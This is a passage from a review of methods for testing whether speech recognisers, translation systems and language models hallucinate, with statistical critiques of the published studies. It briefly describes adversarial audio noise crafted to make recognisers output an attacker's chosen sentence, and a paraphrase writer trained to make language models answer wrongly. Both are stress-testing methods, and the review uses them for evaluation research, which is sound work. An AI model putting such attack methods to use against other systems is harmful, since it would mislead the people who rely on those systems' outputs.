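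Later work with human labels supports giving perplexity a minor role. Barański and colleagues found that GPT-2 perplexity detected hallucinations with an AUROC of at most 0.62 across seven recognisers. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, got 0.66 for Whisper large-v3 alone. But both studies used perplexity by itself to detect hallucinations, which is harder than filtering out gibberish.

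Together, the three thresholds catch only outputs that are almost entirely unrelated to the recording. Whisper's invented mixing bowl, which came after a roughly correct sentence about bread and butter, would not count, because the whole output has a word-count similarity of 0.56 with what the speaker said. A long transcript containing a short invented phrase would not reach the similarity check, because its WER would be too low. The rule is therefore a poor way to estimate a hallucination rate. It could still rank models fairly if partial hallucinations made up a similar share of each model's total, but Frieske and Shi did not check this.

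### Noise at the start and noise throughout

Frieske and Shi added noise at two amplitudes, 0.1 and 0.5, either throughout the recording or only at the start, for half a second or a full second. Noise at the start affected the number of hallucinations. Its length and loudness made only a slight difference, and a full second at the higher amplitude worked best. Noise throughout the recording made all the models less accurate, but in their section on noise they write that it affected misheard words and not hallucinations. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage about the models with 8% label noise, where they report that hallucinations in the unique-unique model rose under every kind of noise.

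They put the noise at the start because they read the 2018 translation experiments as showing that changes there do the most damage. Accounts of those experiments conflict, and one second of noise is a different kind of alteration from an extra word. They hypothesised that noise of the right strength would make the recogniser fail only on heavily memorised sentences, but did not measure memorisation.

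A more likely explanation comes from research on Whisper, which, like these recognisers, pairs an encoder with a decoder that generates one token at a time. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) describes the decoder as a language model guided by audio. When the audio contains little evidence of speech, the decoder relies on text patterns it learned in training. In that study, three OpenAI versions of Whisper produced text for all 1,810 clips that contained no speech.

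Noise at the start leaves the decoder without evidence before it has produced any output. If it begins with an invented phrase, the rest of its output has to continue from that phrase. Moderate noise throughout leaves some evidence for every word, so the recogniser is more likely to get individual words wrong. This explanation would account for the difference Frieske and Shi found, but they did not test it.

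*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) provides some support. With 30% of the audio masked, the small version of Whisper inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetition loops. For wav2vec2, a recogniser without a language model, loops made up less than 2% of insertions, and most of the rest was phonetic garble. This suggests that the decoder causes the loops. It may also mean that whether there is a gap in the evidence matters more than where it is.

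It is also unclear whether Frieske and Shi put the noise before the speech or over its first second. Noise before the speech leaves every word audible, so the alteration preserves meaning. Noise over the first second could hide two or three words, so the test would partly involve removing evidence. Losing three words from a ten-word sentence is enough to raise the WER to 30%, although the similarity check should stop most such cases from counting as hallucinations.

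### What each fault produced

With 8% label noise, Frieske and Shi found hallucinations in only 1% to 2% of the test data for every model except the unique-repeat model, which hallucinated on 8%. The differences between the models became clear when they doubled the number of mismatched utterances. The table shows each model's average WER over four LibriSpeech test sets, two of clear speech and two of harder speech, and the effect of adding noise at the start.

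| Training data | Average WER with 8% label noise (%) | Effect of noise at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 11.4 | Little change |
| Repeat-unique | 12.2 | Little change |
| Unique-unique | 13.9 | More hallucinations; misheard words about the same |
| Repeat-repeat | 15.4 | More oscillations |
| Unique-repeat | 27.4 | Mostly hallucinations both before and after |

The unique-unique model is the test's main success. Noise increased its hallucinations but left the pattern of misheard words about the same, as one would expect if the test measures something other than ordinary inaccuracy. The paper illustrates the increase with a plot of similarity scores, but the text does not give the number of hallucinations before and after adding noise, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

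The researchers also compared each hallucination with the five most similar transcripts in the training data. Most of the unique-repeat model's hallucinations were copies of the wrong transcripts repeated in its training data. The unique-unique model mostly produced new text, with an occasional name or term from the training data.

Frieske and Shi say that the oscillations in their repeat-repeat model match the translation results, but in the translation study the repeat-unique model oscillated. In speech recognition, that model hardly changed. The choice of test inputs may explain part of this difference. Raunak and colleagues tested their models on the source sentences they had used in the "repeat" recipes, whereas Frieske and Shi used standard test sets, which do not contain the repeated recordings and could easily miss a fault tied to them. But the repeat-repeat model's fault was tied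 to only ten recordings, and its average WER on the standard sets was still 35% higher than the baseline's. For now, a tester can't reliably infer the type of training fault from the type of failure.

### How a before-and-after comparison can miss the worst model

The unique-repeat model hallucinated more than any other, but the algorithm's subtraction could class it as not susceptible. Suppose it hallucinates on 80 of 1,000 unaltered recordings, in line with the reported 8%, and noise causes hallucinations on 20 of the others. Suppose the unique-unique model hallucinates on 15 unaltered recordings, and noise adds 40. (The figures for noise are invented.) The subtraction gives 80 − 20 = 60 for the unique-repeat model and 15 − 40 = −25 for the unique-unique model. A negative result counts as susceptible, so only the unique-unique model does, although it hallucinated on 55 recordings and the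 unique-repeat model on 100.

Part of the problem is that the algorithm never adds noise to recordings that already have a high WER. Adding noise to those too would not fix it, because it would still cause only 20 new hallucinations in one model and 40 in the other. The difference measures how much noise changes a model's behaviour, and a model that already hallucinates often may not change much.

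A tester can avoid this by reporting the natural rate $b$ and the share $i$ of the remaining recordings that fail after noise. If the recordings that failed before noise also fail after it, the total rate is

$$b + (1-b)\,i$$

In the example, the unique-unique model is more easily disturbed, with an $i$ of 4.1% compared with 2.2% for the unique-repeat model. But the unique-repeat model is more likely to hallucinate on a noisy recording, because its total rate is 10% compared with 5.5%.

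The unique-repeat model's average WER is more than twice the baseline's, so its fault would be hard to overlook. A milder version might be harder to notice, and it may be common. Barański and colleagues found that, on average, a recogniser's ten most frequent invented phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations. All seven recognisers produced some of the same phrases, including "thank you" and "okay". *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, also found that certain hallucinations recurred frequently when Whisper processed non-speech audio. These recurring phrases resemble the unique-repeat model's output, although short, common phrases could have other causes.

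### How similar the error rates were

Frieske and Shi claim that their method distinguishes hallucinatory models from others with similar WERs. The claim depends mainly on the unique-unique model, whose average WER was 13.9%, compared with 11.4% for the baseline, a relative difference of 22%. The unique-unique model did worse on all four test sets, by 17% to 27%, so many people comparing recognisers would call it the less accurate of the two.

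The extra errors may be hallucinations. If the unique-unique model hallucinated on 2% of utterances and the baseline on none, hallucinations as long as the correct transcripts would add about 1.8 points to the WER. If they were as long relative to the correct transcripts as the passage about Annabel, they would add more than five points. The gap of 2.5 points could therefore consist of ordinary mistakes, hallucinations or a mixture, so the published averages don't show whether the unique-unique model is worse at recognising speech in general.

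The faulty model closest to the baseline was the repeat-unique model, with an average WER of 12.2%. On one of the test sets of clear speech, it did slightly better than the baseline (6.99% against 7.27%). These two models are the closest the study has to a matched pair, and the test found no clear difference between them. The test may have missed the fault, or the repeat-unique model may really be no more prone to hallucinate than the baseline on this kind of speech.

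The comparison between the unique-unique and repeat-repeat models is stronger evidence for the method. Their WERs were 13.9% and 15.4%, and they scored almost the same on two other measures of overlap with the correct transcript, BLEU (75.9 and 75.7) and chrF2 (87.9 for both). Yet noise mainly caused hallucinations in the unique-unique model and oscillations in the repeat-repeat model. If the test only measured general inaccuracy, hallucinations should have risen at least as much in the repeat-repeat model.

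All these scores come from the models with 8% label noise, but Frieske and Shi observed the clear differences in behaviour after raising the noise to 16%, and they do not report WERs for those models. Doubling the number of wrong transcripts probably widened the gap from the baseline, so the models that the test separated most clearly may have differed more than the published figures suggest.

Chance may also explain some of the differences. The paper reports no repeated training runs or error bars, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise in the unique-unique model came from its wrong transcripts.

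### Settings chosen with the answers known

Frieske and Shi set the similarity threshold at 0.2 after looking at where the errors clustered, and chose the limits for WER and perplexity similarly. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic and should be automated. Thresholds fitted to one set of errors usually separate those errors better than new ones. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) describes a safer procedure, in which the researchers calibrated their thresholds on a small set of human labels and then applied them to the rest of the data.

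The choice of noise raises a similar problem. Frieske and Shi tried several settings and kept the one that worked best on LibriSpeech. They then trained a recogniser on 1,119 hours of Common Voice, a crowdsourced collection of people reading sentences from Wikipedia, and again added mismatched transcripts. The recogniser hallucinated, as expected, but the noise setting from LibriSpeech was too weak to induce more hallucinations. Frieske and Shi attribute this to the recordings, which were already noisy, and conclude that the noise has to be tuned to each test set. Training on noisy recordings may also have made the recogniser more resistant, much as adding altered sentences to the training data protected translation models.

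This weakens the claim that the method works without the training data. Running the test doesn't require the data, but Frieske and Shi developed its settings with models they knew to be faulty. If their noise had failed to affect the unique-unique model, they would have known to try stronger noise. An outside tester who sees no change in an unfamiliar recogniser can't tell whether the recogniser is robust or the noise is too weak. Increasing the noise until the recogniser fails doesn't solve this, because every recogniser will fail eventually.

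### Comparing the rule with human judgement

Frieske and Shi did not report how well their three-threshold rule agreed with human labels. Atwany and colleagues later measured this agreement on 500 outputs from several recognisers, with two people labelling each output. Agreement was 0.00 between the rule and a human, and 0.71 between the two people. The rule also agreed poorly with two language models used as judges, GPT-4o mini (0.10) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.14).

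The score of 0.00 is too extreme to take literally. Atwany and colleagues describe the scores as raw agreement, the share of items that get the same label, so a zero would mean that the rule and the person disagreed on practically every output. Even a rule that never flagged anything would agree with the person on every output the person considered free of hallucination. If the person labelled 70% of the sample as hallucinations, that rule would score 0.30.

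The paper's examples also conflict with a score of zero. In one, the recogniser turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", and both the rule and the human classified this as not a hallucination. Its WER of 75% would have qualified it for the sample. The scores may have been corrected for chance agreement, in which case 0.00 would mean that the rule did no better than chance. A rule that flags almost nothing could easily get that score. Alternatively, the labels may not have matched, because the language models' instructions had three categories (hallucination, other error and no error), while the rule gives only a yes or no.

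The rule may also have worked differently in this comparison. Atwany and colleagues used the three published thresholds, but they had to choose their own vectors for cosine similarity because the original paper doesn't specify them. In another of their examples, a recogniser transcribed "it can't be done" as "I'm going to start with the first one," and the rule did not flag it. The two sentences share no words, so their similarity would be zero if the vectors were based on matching words. Either the similarity was at least 0.2, or FLAN-T5's perplexity on the output, an ordinary English sentence, was at least 200. The sample also included 50 outputs that the researchers had shuffled to simulate hallucinations. If shuffling meant giving a recording another recording's transcript, the rule was designed to catch these cases.

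The sample also limits the result because every output in it had a WER above 60%. All of them therefore exceeded the rule's 30% threshold, so the comparison tested only the similarity and perplexity checks. The sample also left out correct and nearly correct transcripts, on which the rule and a human would usually agree. Agreement on a typical set of outputs would probably be much higher, but mostly because of these easy cases.

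Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Atwany and colleagues told the language models to count major changes of meaning as hallucinations. In one example from their instructions, a patient who should take paracetamol and rest is instead told to take amoxicillin and have surgery. The two sentences have a word-count similarity of 0.69, so Frieske and Shi's rule would not count this dangerous mistake as a hallucination.

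The comparison is therefore good evidence that one can't expect the published thresholds to give human-like labels for other recognisers. It is weak evidence about the original experiment, because Atwany and colleagues did not test the five models or compare outputs before and after adding noise.

Jasiński and colleagues provide a more informative estimate of how well text measures can detect hallucinations. They trained a classifier on human-labelled outputs from Whisper large-v3, using measures that included WER and perplexity. It caught 74% of hallucinations, but only 54% of the outputs it flagged were hallucinations. It performed better than a simpler classifier that added up weighted scores, which suggests that interactions between the measures matter. Three fixed thresholds, chosen without human labels, would probably do worse on the same outputs.

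## Released models compared on altered inputs

Testers can alter the same inputs for several released models and compare how often each one hallucinates, even though nobody knows the models' true susceptibility in advance. Published comparisons cover translation systems, speech recognisers and language models. The models' ranking often depends on the alteration, the number of attempts or how the researchers scored the outputs.

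### Five translation systems on the same sentences

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) compared five systems translating from English into 31 languages. Three were versions of the multilingual model M2M-100, with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters. The fourth, SMaLL100, has 330 million parameters and was distilled from the largest M2M-100 model. The fifth was the March 2023 version of ChatGPT. All five are now old, so the study is useful mainly for its method.

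The sentences came from FLORES, a set of 2,009 Wikipedia sentences with translations into 101 languages. The researchers made three altered copies of each sentence they tested. In the first, they misspelled words by changing each character with a probability of 1%. In the second, they put a frequent token or a punctuation mark at the front. In the third, they wrongly capitalised at least one word.

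If each model is tested only on the sentences it first translated acceptably, as in the earlier translation tests, a weak model gets an easier set than a strong one. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore kept only sentences that all five systems had translated acceptably, with a score above 9 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts pieces of words. They ranked these sentences by their average score across the systems and tested the top 20%, or about 402 per language. A system failed if its translation of the altered sentence scored below 3. They excluded Tamil because too few sentences qualified.

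This selection makes the comparison fairer, but it restricts the test to sentences that every system translates well. Because it sets only a minimum for quality, one system may still translate those sentences much better than another.

The table groups failure rates by how much parallel training text exists for each language. The counts in brackets are based on the assumption that each system translated three altered copies of each of 402 sentences per language. On that assumption, the published percentages correspond almost exactly to whole numbers of failures.

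| System | Low-resource (7 languages) | Mid-resource (19 languages) | High-resource (5 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M large | 0.296% (25) | 0.017% (4) | 0% |
| M2M small | 0.261% (22) | 0.140% (32) | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% (18) | 0.009% (2) | 0.017% (1) |
| M2M medium | 0.083% (7) | 0.035% (8) | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% (5) | 0.183% (42) | 0% |

The largest M2M model has the highest rate for low-resource languages, but the ranking depends on very few failures in very few languages. Of its 25 failures in the seven low-resource languages, 24 occurred in three languages and one in a fourth. All 18 of SMaLL100's failures in this group occurred in two languages. Both models did significantly worse than the small M2M model on Asturian. Pooling all 31 languages changes the order: the small M2M model has the most failures (54), followed by ChatGPT (47), the large M2M model (29), SMaLL100 (21)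 and the medium M2M model (15).

Some of these failures also have very low scores for reasons other than hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues' detectors for natural hallucinations flagged more than 85% of the failures. The rest were usually serious mistranslations, copies of the English or text in the wrong language.

### Does a good original translation protect a sentence?

Guerreiro and colleagues asked whether sentences with better original translations were less likely to fail after alteration. For the four conventional translation models, the correlation between the original spBLEU score and failure was between −0.02 and −0.05. They concluded that the two are not correlated.

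That conclusion is too strong, because failures this rare can't produce a large correlation. For a yes/no outcome that occurs in a share $p$ of cases, the correlation is

$$r = d\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $d$ is the difference in average original score between the sentences that failed and the rest, measured in standard deviations. The large M2M model failed on 29 of about 37,400 altered sentences, so the square root is about 0.028. A correlation of −0.02 then means that the failed sentences had started about 0.7 standard deviations below the average. For the other three models, the same calculation gives 1.3 to 1.5. If the researchers counted each original sentence once instead of counting its three altered copies separately, the differences shrink to between roughly 0.4 and 0.9.

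Original quality may therefore matter quite a lot, although some of the difference could come from the mix of languages, since low-resource languages tend to have both lower scores and more failures. The weak correlation does show that quality can't predict which individual sentences will fail, because very few do.

The correlation also compares sentences within one model, whereas a susceptibility test has to compare whole models. The study reports ordinary translation quality for five of the seven low-resource languages. On those five, the large M2M model averaged 32.7 spBLEU and the small one 20.0, yet across all seven the large model had 25 failures and the small one 22. The large model was not clearly less likely to fail, which suggests that the test measures more than ordinary translation quality, though the failures are too few to be sure.

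### Altered and unaltered sentences rank the models differently

Guerreiro and colleagues also looked for hallucinations on unaltered sentences. One of their detectors measured how much the source sentence contributed to the output, and the other detected repeated four-word sequences. The first needs access to a model's internal workings, so they left ChatGPT out.

For low-resource languages, the average rates on unaltered sentences were 15.2% for the small M2M model, 12.5% for the medium one, 11.2% for the large one and 2.4% for SMaLL100. On altered sentences, the medium model did best of the four and the large model did worst, even though the large model had the lower rate of the two on unaltered sentences.

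Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of models,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The ranks differ by 2 places for the large and medium models and by 1 place for the other two. The squared differences add up to 10, which makes the rank correlation exactly zero.

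With four models, this study cannot settle whether failures on altered inputs are related to ordinary hallucination, because even perfect agreement or perfect reversal between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 12. A shift of only a few failures would swap the large and small models in the altered test and change the correlation to 0.4. For mid-resource languages, the correlation is 0.8.

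The altered test also covered only translation out of English, while the unaltered test averaged over both directions, and their sets of low-resource languages share only five members. Tamil, for instance, counts only in the unaltered test, and the large model translated into Tamil very badly (spBLEU 3.9). A few such languages can dominate an average. The large model's mean rate was 11.2%, but its median was 2.2%.

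Even a perfect study might rank models differently by induced failures than by natural hallucinations, because the altered-input test excludes sentences that a model can hardly translate, and most natural hallucinations may occur on those sentences. Human-labelled natural hallucinations are a better test of whether induced failures predict natural ones.

### Language models as translators

ChatGPT failed in different ways from the conventional systems. Its failures included text in the wrong language and extra text after the translation. Given a sentence about the history of Luxembourg with a stray "it" in front, ChatGPT replied in Vietnamese that this was an English sentence and nobody could translate it into Vietnamese. It never produced the loops of repeated characters that were common when the M2M models failed.

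Guerreiro and colleagues found that the vast majority of ChatGPT's failures disappeared when they asked it again. They used its default settings, which make its word choice partly random, so some of the failures might have happened without any alteration. The conventional systems used beam search, which normally gives the same translation every time. A fair comparison would also send ChatGPT the unaltered sentence several times and subtract the failures that occur anyway.

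Farinhas, de Souza and Martins (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models*, used the same three alterations to test LLaMA and Alpaca, two early language models with 7 billion parameters each. Alpaca is LLaMA trained further on 52,000 examples of following instructions. From English to Czech, the two models scored nearly the same on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality (71.6 for LLaMA and 71.4 for Alpaca), but LLaMA hallucinated on 10.2% of the sentences it had first translated acceptably, and Alpaca on 2.3%. From English to Ukrainian, the rates were 21.2% and 5.8%.

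These results don't establish that LLaMA and Alpaca are equal in quality but differ in susceptibility. BLEURT, another learned measure, favoured Alpaca on Czech by more than four points. LLaMA also used the wrong language in 21.5% of its ordinary translations into Czech, compared with 4.5% for Alpaca. If an extra word sometimes makes LLaMA answer in English, the test counts that answer as a hallucination even when it copies the source faithfully.

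A model's ranking also depends partly on the settings used to generate its output. When Farinhas and colleagues sampled several translations from LLaMA and used a quality estimator to choose among them, LLaMA's hallucination rate on Czech fell to 2.3%, the same as Alpaca's without this step.

### Speech recognisers under noise and in new domains

Atwany and colleagues tested about 20 speech recognisers on altered recordings and naturally harder ones. They altered 1,000 clips from several domains by adding quiet white noise, changing the speed by up to 10%, or shifting the pitch by up to two semitones. The harder recordings included meetings, court hearings and mock medical consultations.

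Changes of pitch and speed raised both the word error rate (WER) and the hallucination error rate (HER) by about 242% in Whisper and SeamlessM4T, two recognisers that generate text with a decoder. White noise raised them by about 142%. In wav2vec2, which has no such decoder, HER rose by 50%. Atwany and colleagues interpret this as a difference in robustness, but the same absolute rise gives a smaller percentage increase in a model that starts from a higher rate. For example, a rise from 2% to 6.8% is a 240% increase, while a rise from 20% to 30% is only a 50% increase, although it adds about twice as many hallucinations.

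The results also make it hard to separate hallucination from inaccuracy. WER and HER rose by about the same proportion in Whisper and SeamlessM4T, so the alterations seem to have increased hallucinations only about as much as other errors. Natural changes of domain had a similar effect. The researchers measured each domain's distance from clean audiobooks by comparing the recognisers' average internal activations. HER rose with this distance (a correlation of 0.91), but WER rose almost as regularly.

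Comparing two recognisers with nearly equal WERs on the same recordings avoids part of this difficulty. HuBERT-large, which has no decoder, and Whisper-small.en, which has one, have nearly equal WERs on SLUE-VoxCeleb, a set of conversational clips from YouTube. The table compares them on this set and four others.

| Recordings | HuBERT-large: WER (%) | HuBERT-large: HER (%) | Whisper-small.en: WER (%) | Whisper-small.en: HER (%) |
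|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation (SLUE-VoxCeleb) | 21.3 | 2.4 | 20.8 | 10.7 |
| Noisy audiobooks | 3.6 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| Meetings | 44.4 | 29.5 | 24.5 | 13.7 |
| Air traffic control | 50.0 | 11.0 | 68.8 | 29.2 |
| Adversarial recordings | 109.8 | 100.0 | 50.9 | 72.9 |

On 1,000 recordings of conversation, Whisper-small.en produced 107 hallucinations and HuBERT-large produced 24, although their WERs differ by only half a percentage point. The gap is far too large to be chance, but its size depends on the judge's instructions. When Atwany and colleagues had the same language model choose among five types of error instead of three labels, the rates became 15.9% and 6.5%.

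The form of the errors may also explain some of the gap. A recogniser with a decoder tends to produce proper words and sentences even when it is wrong, while one without a decoder may produce misspelled fragments. A judge given only the text could more easily label the fluent errors as hallucinations and the fragments as mishearings.

The two models' WERs are also nearly equal on noisy audiobooks, but HuBERT-large has slightly more hallucinations there (13 against 9, which could be chance). Across the twelve non-adversarial sets in the study's main results, HuBERT-large has the higher HER on six, Whisper-small.en on five, and they tie on one. Which model is more prone to hallucinate therefore depends on the recordings, and on most sets the WERs differ too.

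Two models can be equally accurate on easy recordings but perform differently on hard ones. HuBERT-large and Whisper large-v3 both have a WER of 2.2% on clean audiobooks, but on noisy ones HuBERT-large's WER rises to 3.6% and Whisper large-v3's only to 2.6%. HuBERT-large also hallucinates more on the noisy audiobooks (13 hallucinations against 4). The extra hallucinations reflect its greater loss of accuracy in noise, but a tester who had matched the two models on clean speech might attribute them to a specific tendency to hallucinate.

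### An attack that reverses the order

HuBERT-large had hallucinated far less than Whisper-small.en, but on the adversarial recordings its rate was 100.0%, compared with 72.9% for Whisper-small.en. The published percentages fit a set of 255 recordings, so the difference is not due to chance, but it has little to do with how readily either model invents text.

The recordings appear to come from the research for *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022). The researchers added faint noise to speech, at about a thousandth of the speech's power, to make a recogniser output a sentence they had chosen. They designed the noise using recognisers pretrained on unlabelled audio, including HuBERT, and found that it often worked on similar models they had not used to design it.

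HuBERT-large's WER of 109.8% means that its transcripts had almost nothing to do with the words spoken, which is the result a successful attack would produce. The output fits the usual definition of hallucination, since it is fluent and unrelated to what a person hears, but the attacker supplied the sentence. A recogniser that the noise wasn't designed for would have an advantage in this comparison, even if it were very prone to hallucinate in ordinary use.

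Whisper-small.en failed differently. The judge labelled 72.9% of its outputs as hallucinations, although its WER was only 50.9%. Even if all its other transcripts were perfect, the flagged ones would average a WER of about 70% (assuming similar lengths), so they must have contained a fair number of the right words. Many were probably partly correct transcripts whose errors seriously changed the meaning, which the judge also counted as hallucination.

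The full results also point to general breakdown. Across the 17 recognisers in the main table, ranking by HER gives almost the same order as ranking by WER on the adversarial recordings, with a rank correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.62 on conversation. The correlation between the HER rankings on adversarial recordings and on conversation is −0.17. Eleven of the 17 recognisers are versions of Whisper, so these figures partly reflect one family, but they give no support for using this attack to estimate how models behave in conversation.

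Each recording in the set comes with the words spoken and the sentence the attacker wanted the model to output. Comparing every output with both would distinguish the explanations. An output close to the attacker's sentence is a successful attack, and one close to neither is a breakdown or an invention.

### A false detail in a medical case

Researchers can alter a language model's input by adding a falsehood to the prompt, which has no close equivalent in translation or speech. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) planted fabricated details in descriptions of patients. According to the software company Respan, they tested six models on 300 cases, each with one false detail such as an invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease.

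Omar and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the false detail. Rates ranged from 50% to 82%. A cautionary instruction in the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the models, from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, made no significant difference.

The same group later tested GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, *New model, old risks*, GPT-5's rate was 65% by default and 7.67% with the cautionary instruction. If the two studies are comparable, GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without the instruction (65% against 53%) and much better with it (7.67% against 23%), so which model looks more prone to hallucinate depends on whether the instruction is included.

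A possible explanation is that the test measures both how far a model trusts its user and how well it obeys instructions. A model that accepts a doctor's mention of an unfamiliar medical test and reasons from there has failed, but it did not introduce the falsehood, as it would by inventing a test that nobody mentioned. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such studies, classes the design as unlike real-world use because it relies on intentional misrepresentation. Real patient records do contain mistakes, but a failure rate measured on cases that all contain a mistake can't predict how often a model will go wrong in a clinic.

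In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five language models 100 orthodontic questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist. Any substantive elaboration on the nonexistent thing is unsupported by construction, which makes scoring easier because nobody has to look up whether it is true. They also point out that a plain hallucination rate counts an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol equally, although a clinician would act on them very differently. Two models with the same rate could therefore carry different risks.

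### Requests for software that doesn't exist

Some of the most recent comparisons of whole models concern programming. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on 270 coding requests that were impossible to fulfil as written, some because they named a software package that doesn't exist. A model that wrote code for such a package had hallucinated.

Hallucination rates varied widely with how plausible the request looked. The models hallucinated on 94% of requests about invented packages in npm, the main library of JavaScript software. The rate was 14% for misspelled versions of real package names and 5% for altered versions of classic programming problems. A tester could therefore make almost any model look good or bad by choosing the mix of requests.

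Requests that make nearly every model hallucinate, or none, are also of little use for ranking. On 33 of the 270 requests, at least 16 of the 17 models hallucinated, and on another 10 none did. Adding more requests like these would change every model's rate without separating the models. Even the five largest models hallucinated 87% of the time on invented npm packages. Invented Java functions are more useful for ranking because the rate was 33% over all models but only 15% for the largest ones.

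Deciding how to treat missing answers is also difficult. On some requests, two reasoning models from MiniMax used all 16,384 tokens they were allowed without answering. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models of 2026 for invented packages, and one refused 31.51% of prompts. According to the paper, the prompts the model did answer may not be a random selection.

Suppose, for example, that that model invents a package in 10% of its answers. Its rate over all prompts, including those it refused, is then 6.8%. If it would have invented a package in 30% of the prompts it refused, its rate with no refusals would have been 16.3%. All three figures are valid but measure different things, so a comparison has to state which one it uses and apply the same rule to every model.

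The source of the prompts had a more consistent effect on the same five models. Each invented packages more often when another language model had written the prompts than when they came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other questions. A shift in the same direction for all models is less likely to change their ranking than one that affects only some, but it still makes rates from different studies hard to compare.

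### Paraphrased questions

A paraphrase changes the wording of a question but must still ask the same thing. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write paraphrases that cause mistakes. The paraphrase writer earned a reward when its rewording kept the meaning, differed from other rewordings and made Qwen2.5-3B give a wrong answer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

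They then tested eight language models on three sets of factual questions, using two versions of the paraphrase writer, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 3 billion. They tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly. They reported the share of these questions that the model got wrong when given one paraphrase, and the share it got wrong for at least one of five paraphrases. The table shows some of the results.

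| Question set | Model | Correct before (%) | Smaller writer: one paraphrase (%) | Smaller writer: any of five (%) | Larger writer: one paraphrase (%) | Larger writer: any of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.1 | 32.1 | 83.3 | 48.0 | 87.0 |
| TruthfulQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 31.3 | 29.1 | 67.6 | 55.1 | 87.0 |
| TruthfulQA | GPT-5 | 82.8 | 4.5 | 11.9 | 6.2 | 14.6 |
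| PopQA | Qwen2.5-3B | 11.9 | 30.1 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 82.2 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 60.8 |
| PopQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0 | 43.8 | 57.1 | 49.8 | 65.4 |

Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 246 and 247 TruthfulQA questions correctly, respectively. Qwen2.5-3B failed slightly more often with one paraphrase from the smaller writer, and LLaMA-3.1-8B failed slightly more often with one from the larger writer, but both differences are small enough to be chance. With five paraphrases from the smaller writer, LLaMA-3.1-8B failed clearly less often than Qwen2.5-3B. With five from the larger writer, both models failed on 87% of questions. Both writers trained against Qwen2.5-3B, so its results may overstate its weakness. HuBERT similarly did badly on noise designed for recognisers of its kind.

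DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a better example of matched models. Their accuracies on PopQA differ by less than a point, and DeepSeek-R1 failed more often in all four comparisons, each based on more than 4,500 questions. This order held when the paraphrase writer or the number of attempts changed, and no other near-matched pair here showed the same consistency. The comparison may still be biased, because DeepSeek-V3 judged which paraphrases were valid and may have favored wordings it handled well.

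The number of paraphrases tried can reverse a ranking even when they all come from the same writer. On PopQA with the larger writer, DeepSeek-V3 failed more often than Qwen2.5-3B on one paraphrase (46.3% against 37.6%) but less often on at least one of five (60.8% against 82.2%). If failures on different paraphrases were independent, the rates for five would be about 96% and 90%. DeepSeek-V3's failures must therefore be concentrated on questions that it gets wrong in many wordings, while Qwen2.5-3B's are spread over more questions. A user who asks once would prefer Qwen2.5-3B, but a user who needs every wording to work would prefer DeepSeek-V3.

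The ranking mostly follows accuracy, though. On TruthfulQA, with one paraphrase from the larger paraphrasing model, the eight models' rankings by accuracy and by robustness have a rank correlation of 0.81, and GPT-5 is at the top of both. Yu and colleagues tested each model only on questions it had first answered correctly, so GPT-5 faced many questions that the weaker models did not, and it still failed least. This means the models were not all tested on the same questions, unlike in the translation study, which selected shared sentences. A weak model's correct answers may also include more lucky guesses, which a new wording would easily change.

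Paraphrasing models also differ in how often they preserve the original meaning. DeepSeek-V3 judged 87% of the larger trained model's paraphrases valid, but only 65% of those from an untrained Qwen2.5-3B. The failure rate counts an invalid paraphrase as no failure, so invalid paraphrases lower the tested model's rate. LLaMA-3.1-8B's rate was 55% with the trained model's paraphrases and 34% with the untrained model's. Dividing each rate by the share of valid paraphrases gives about 63% and 53%, so the difference in validity accounts for roughly half of the original gap.

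A model can also fail a paraphrased question for reasons other than unstable knowledge. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that accuracy on law and ethics questions fell by 19.8 percentage points when the wording changed. It attributes such drops to contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the models' training data and the models matched the familiar wording. A contaminated model could look more susceptible than an uncontaminated one with the same accuracy. A tester without the training data can reduce this risk by writing new questions, but can't check how much contamination affected an existing benchmark.

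*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found severe variation in benchmark results even after smaller changes, such as shuffling the examples in the prompt or the order of the answer options. In *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, average hallucination rates ranged from 23.2% to 31.3% across five older open models, and from 18.1% to 38.3% across prompt styles. The range across prompt styles was more than twice as wide as the range across models, so rates from studies with different prompts can't be used to rank models.

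### Reading a ranking when nobody knows the right answer

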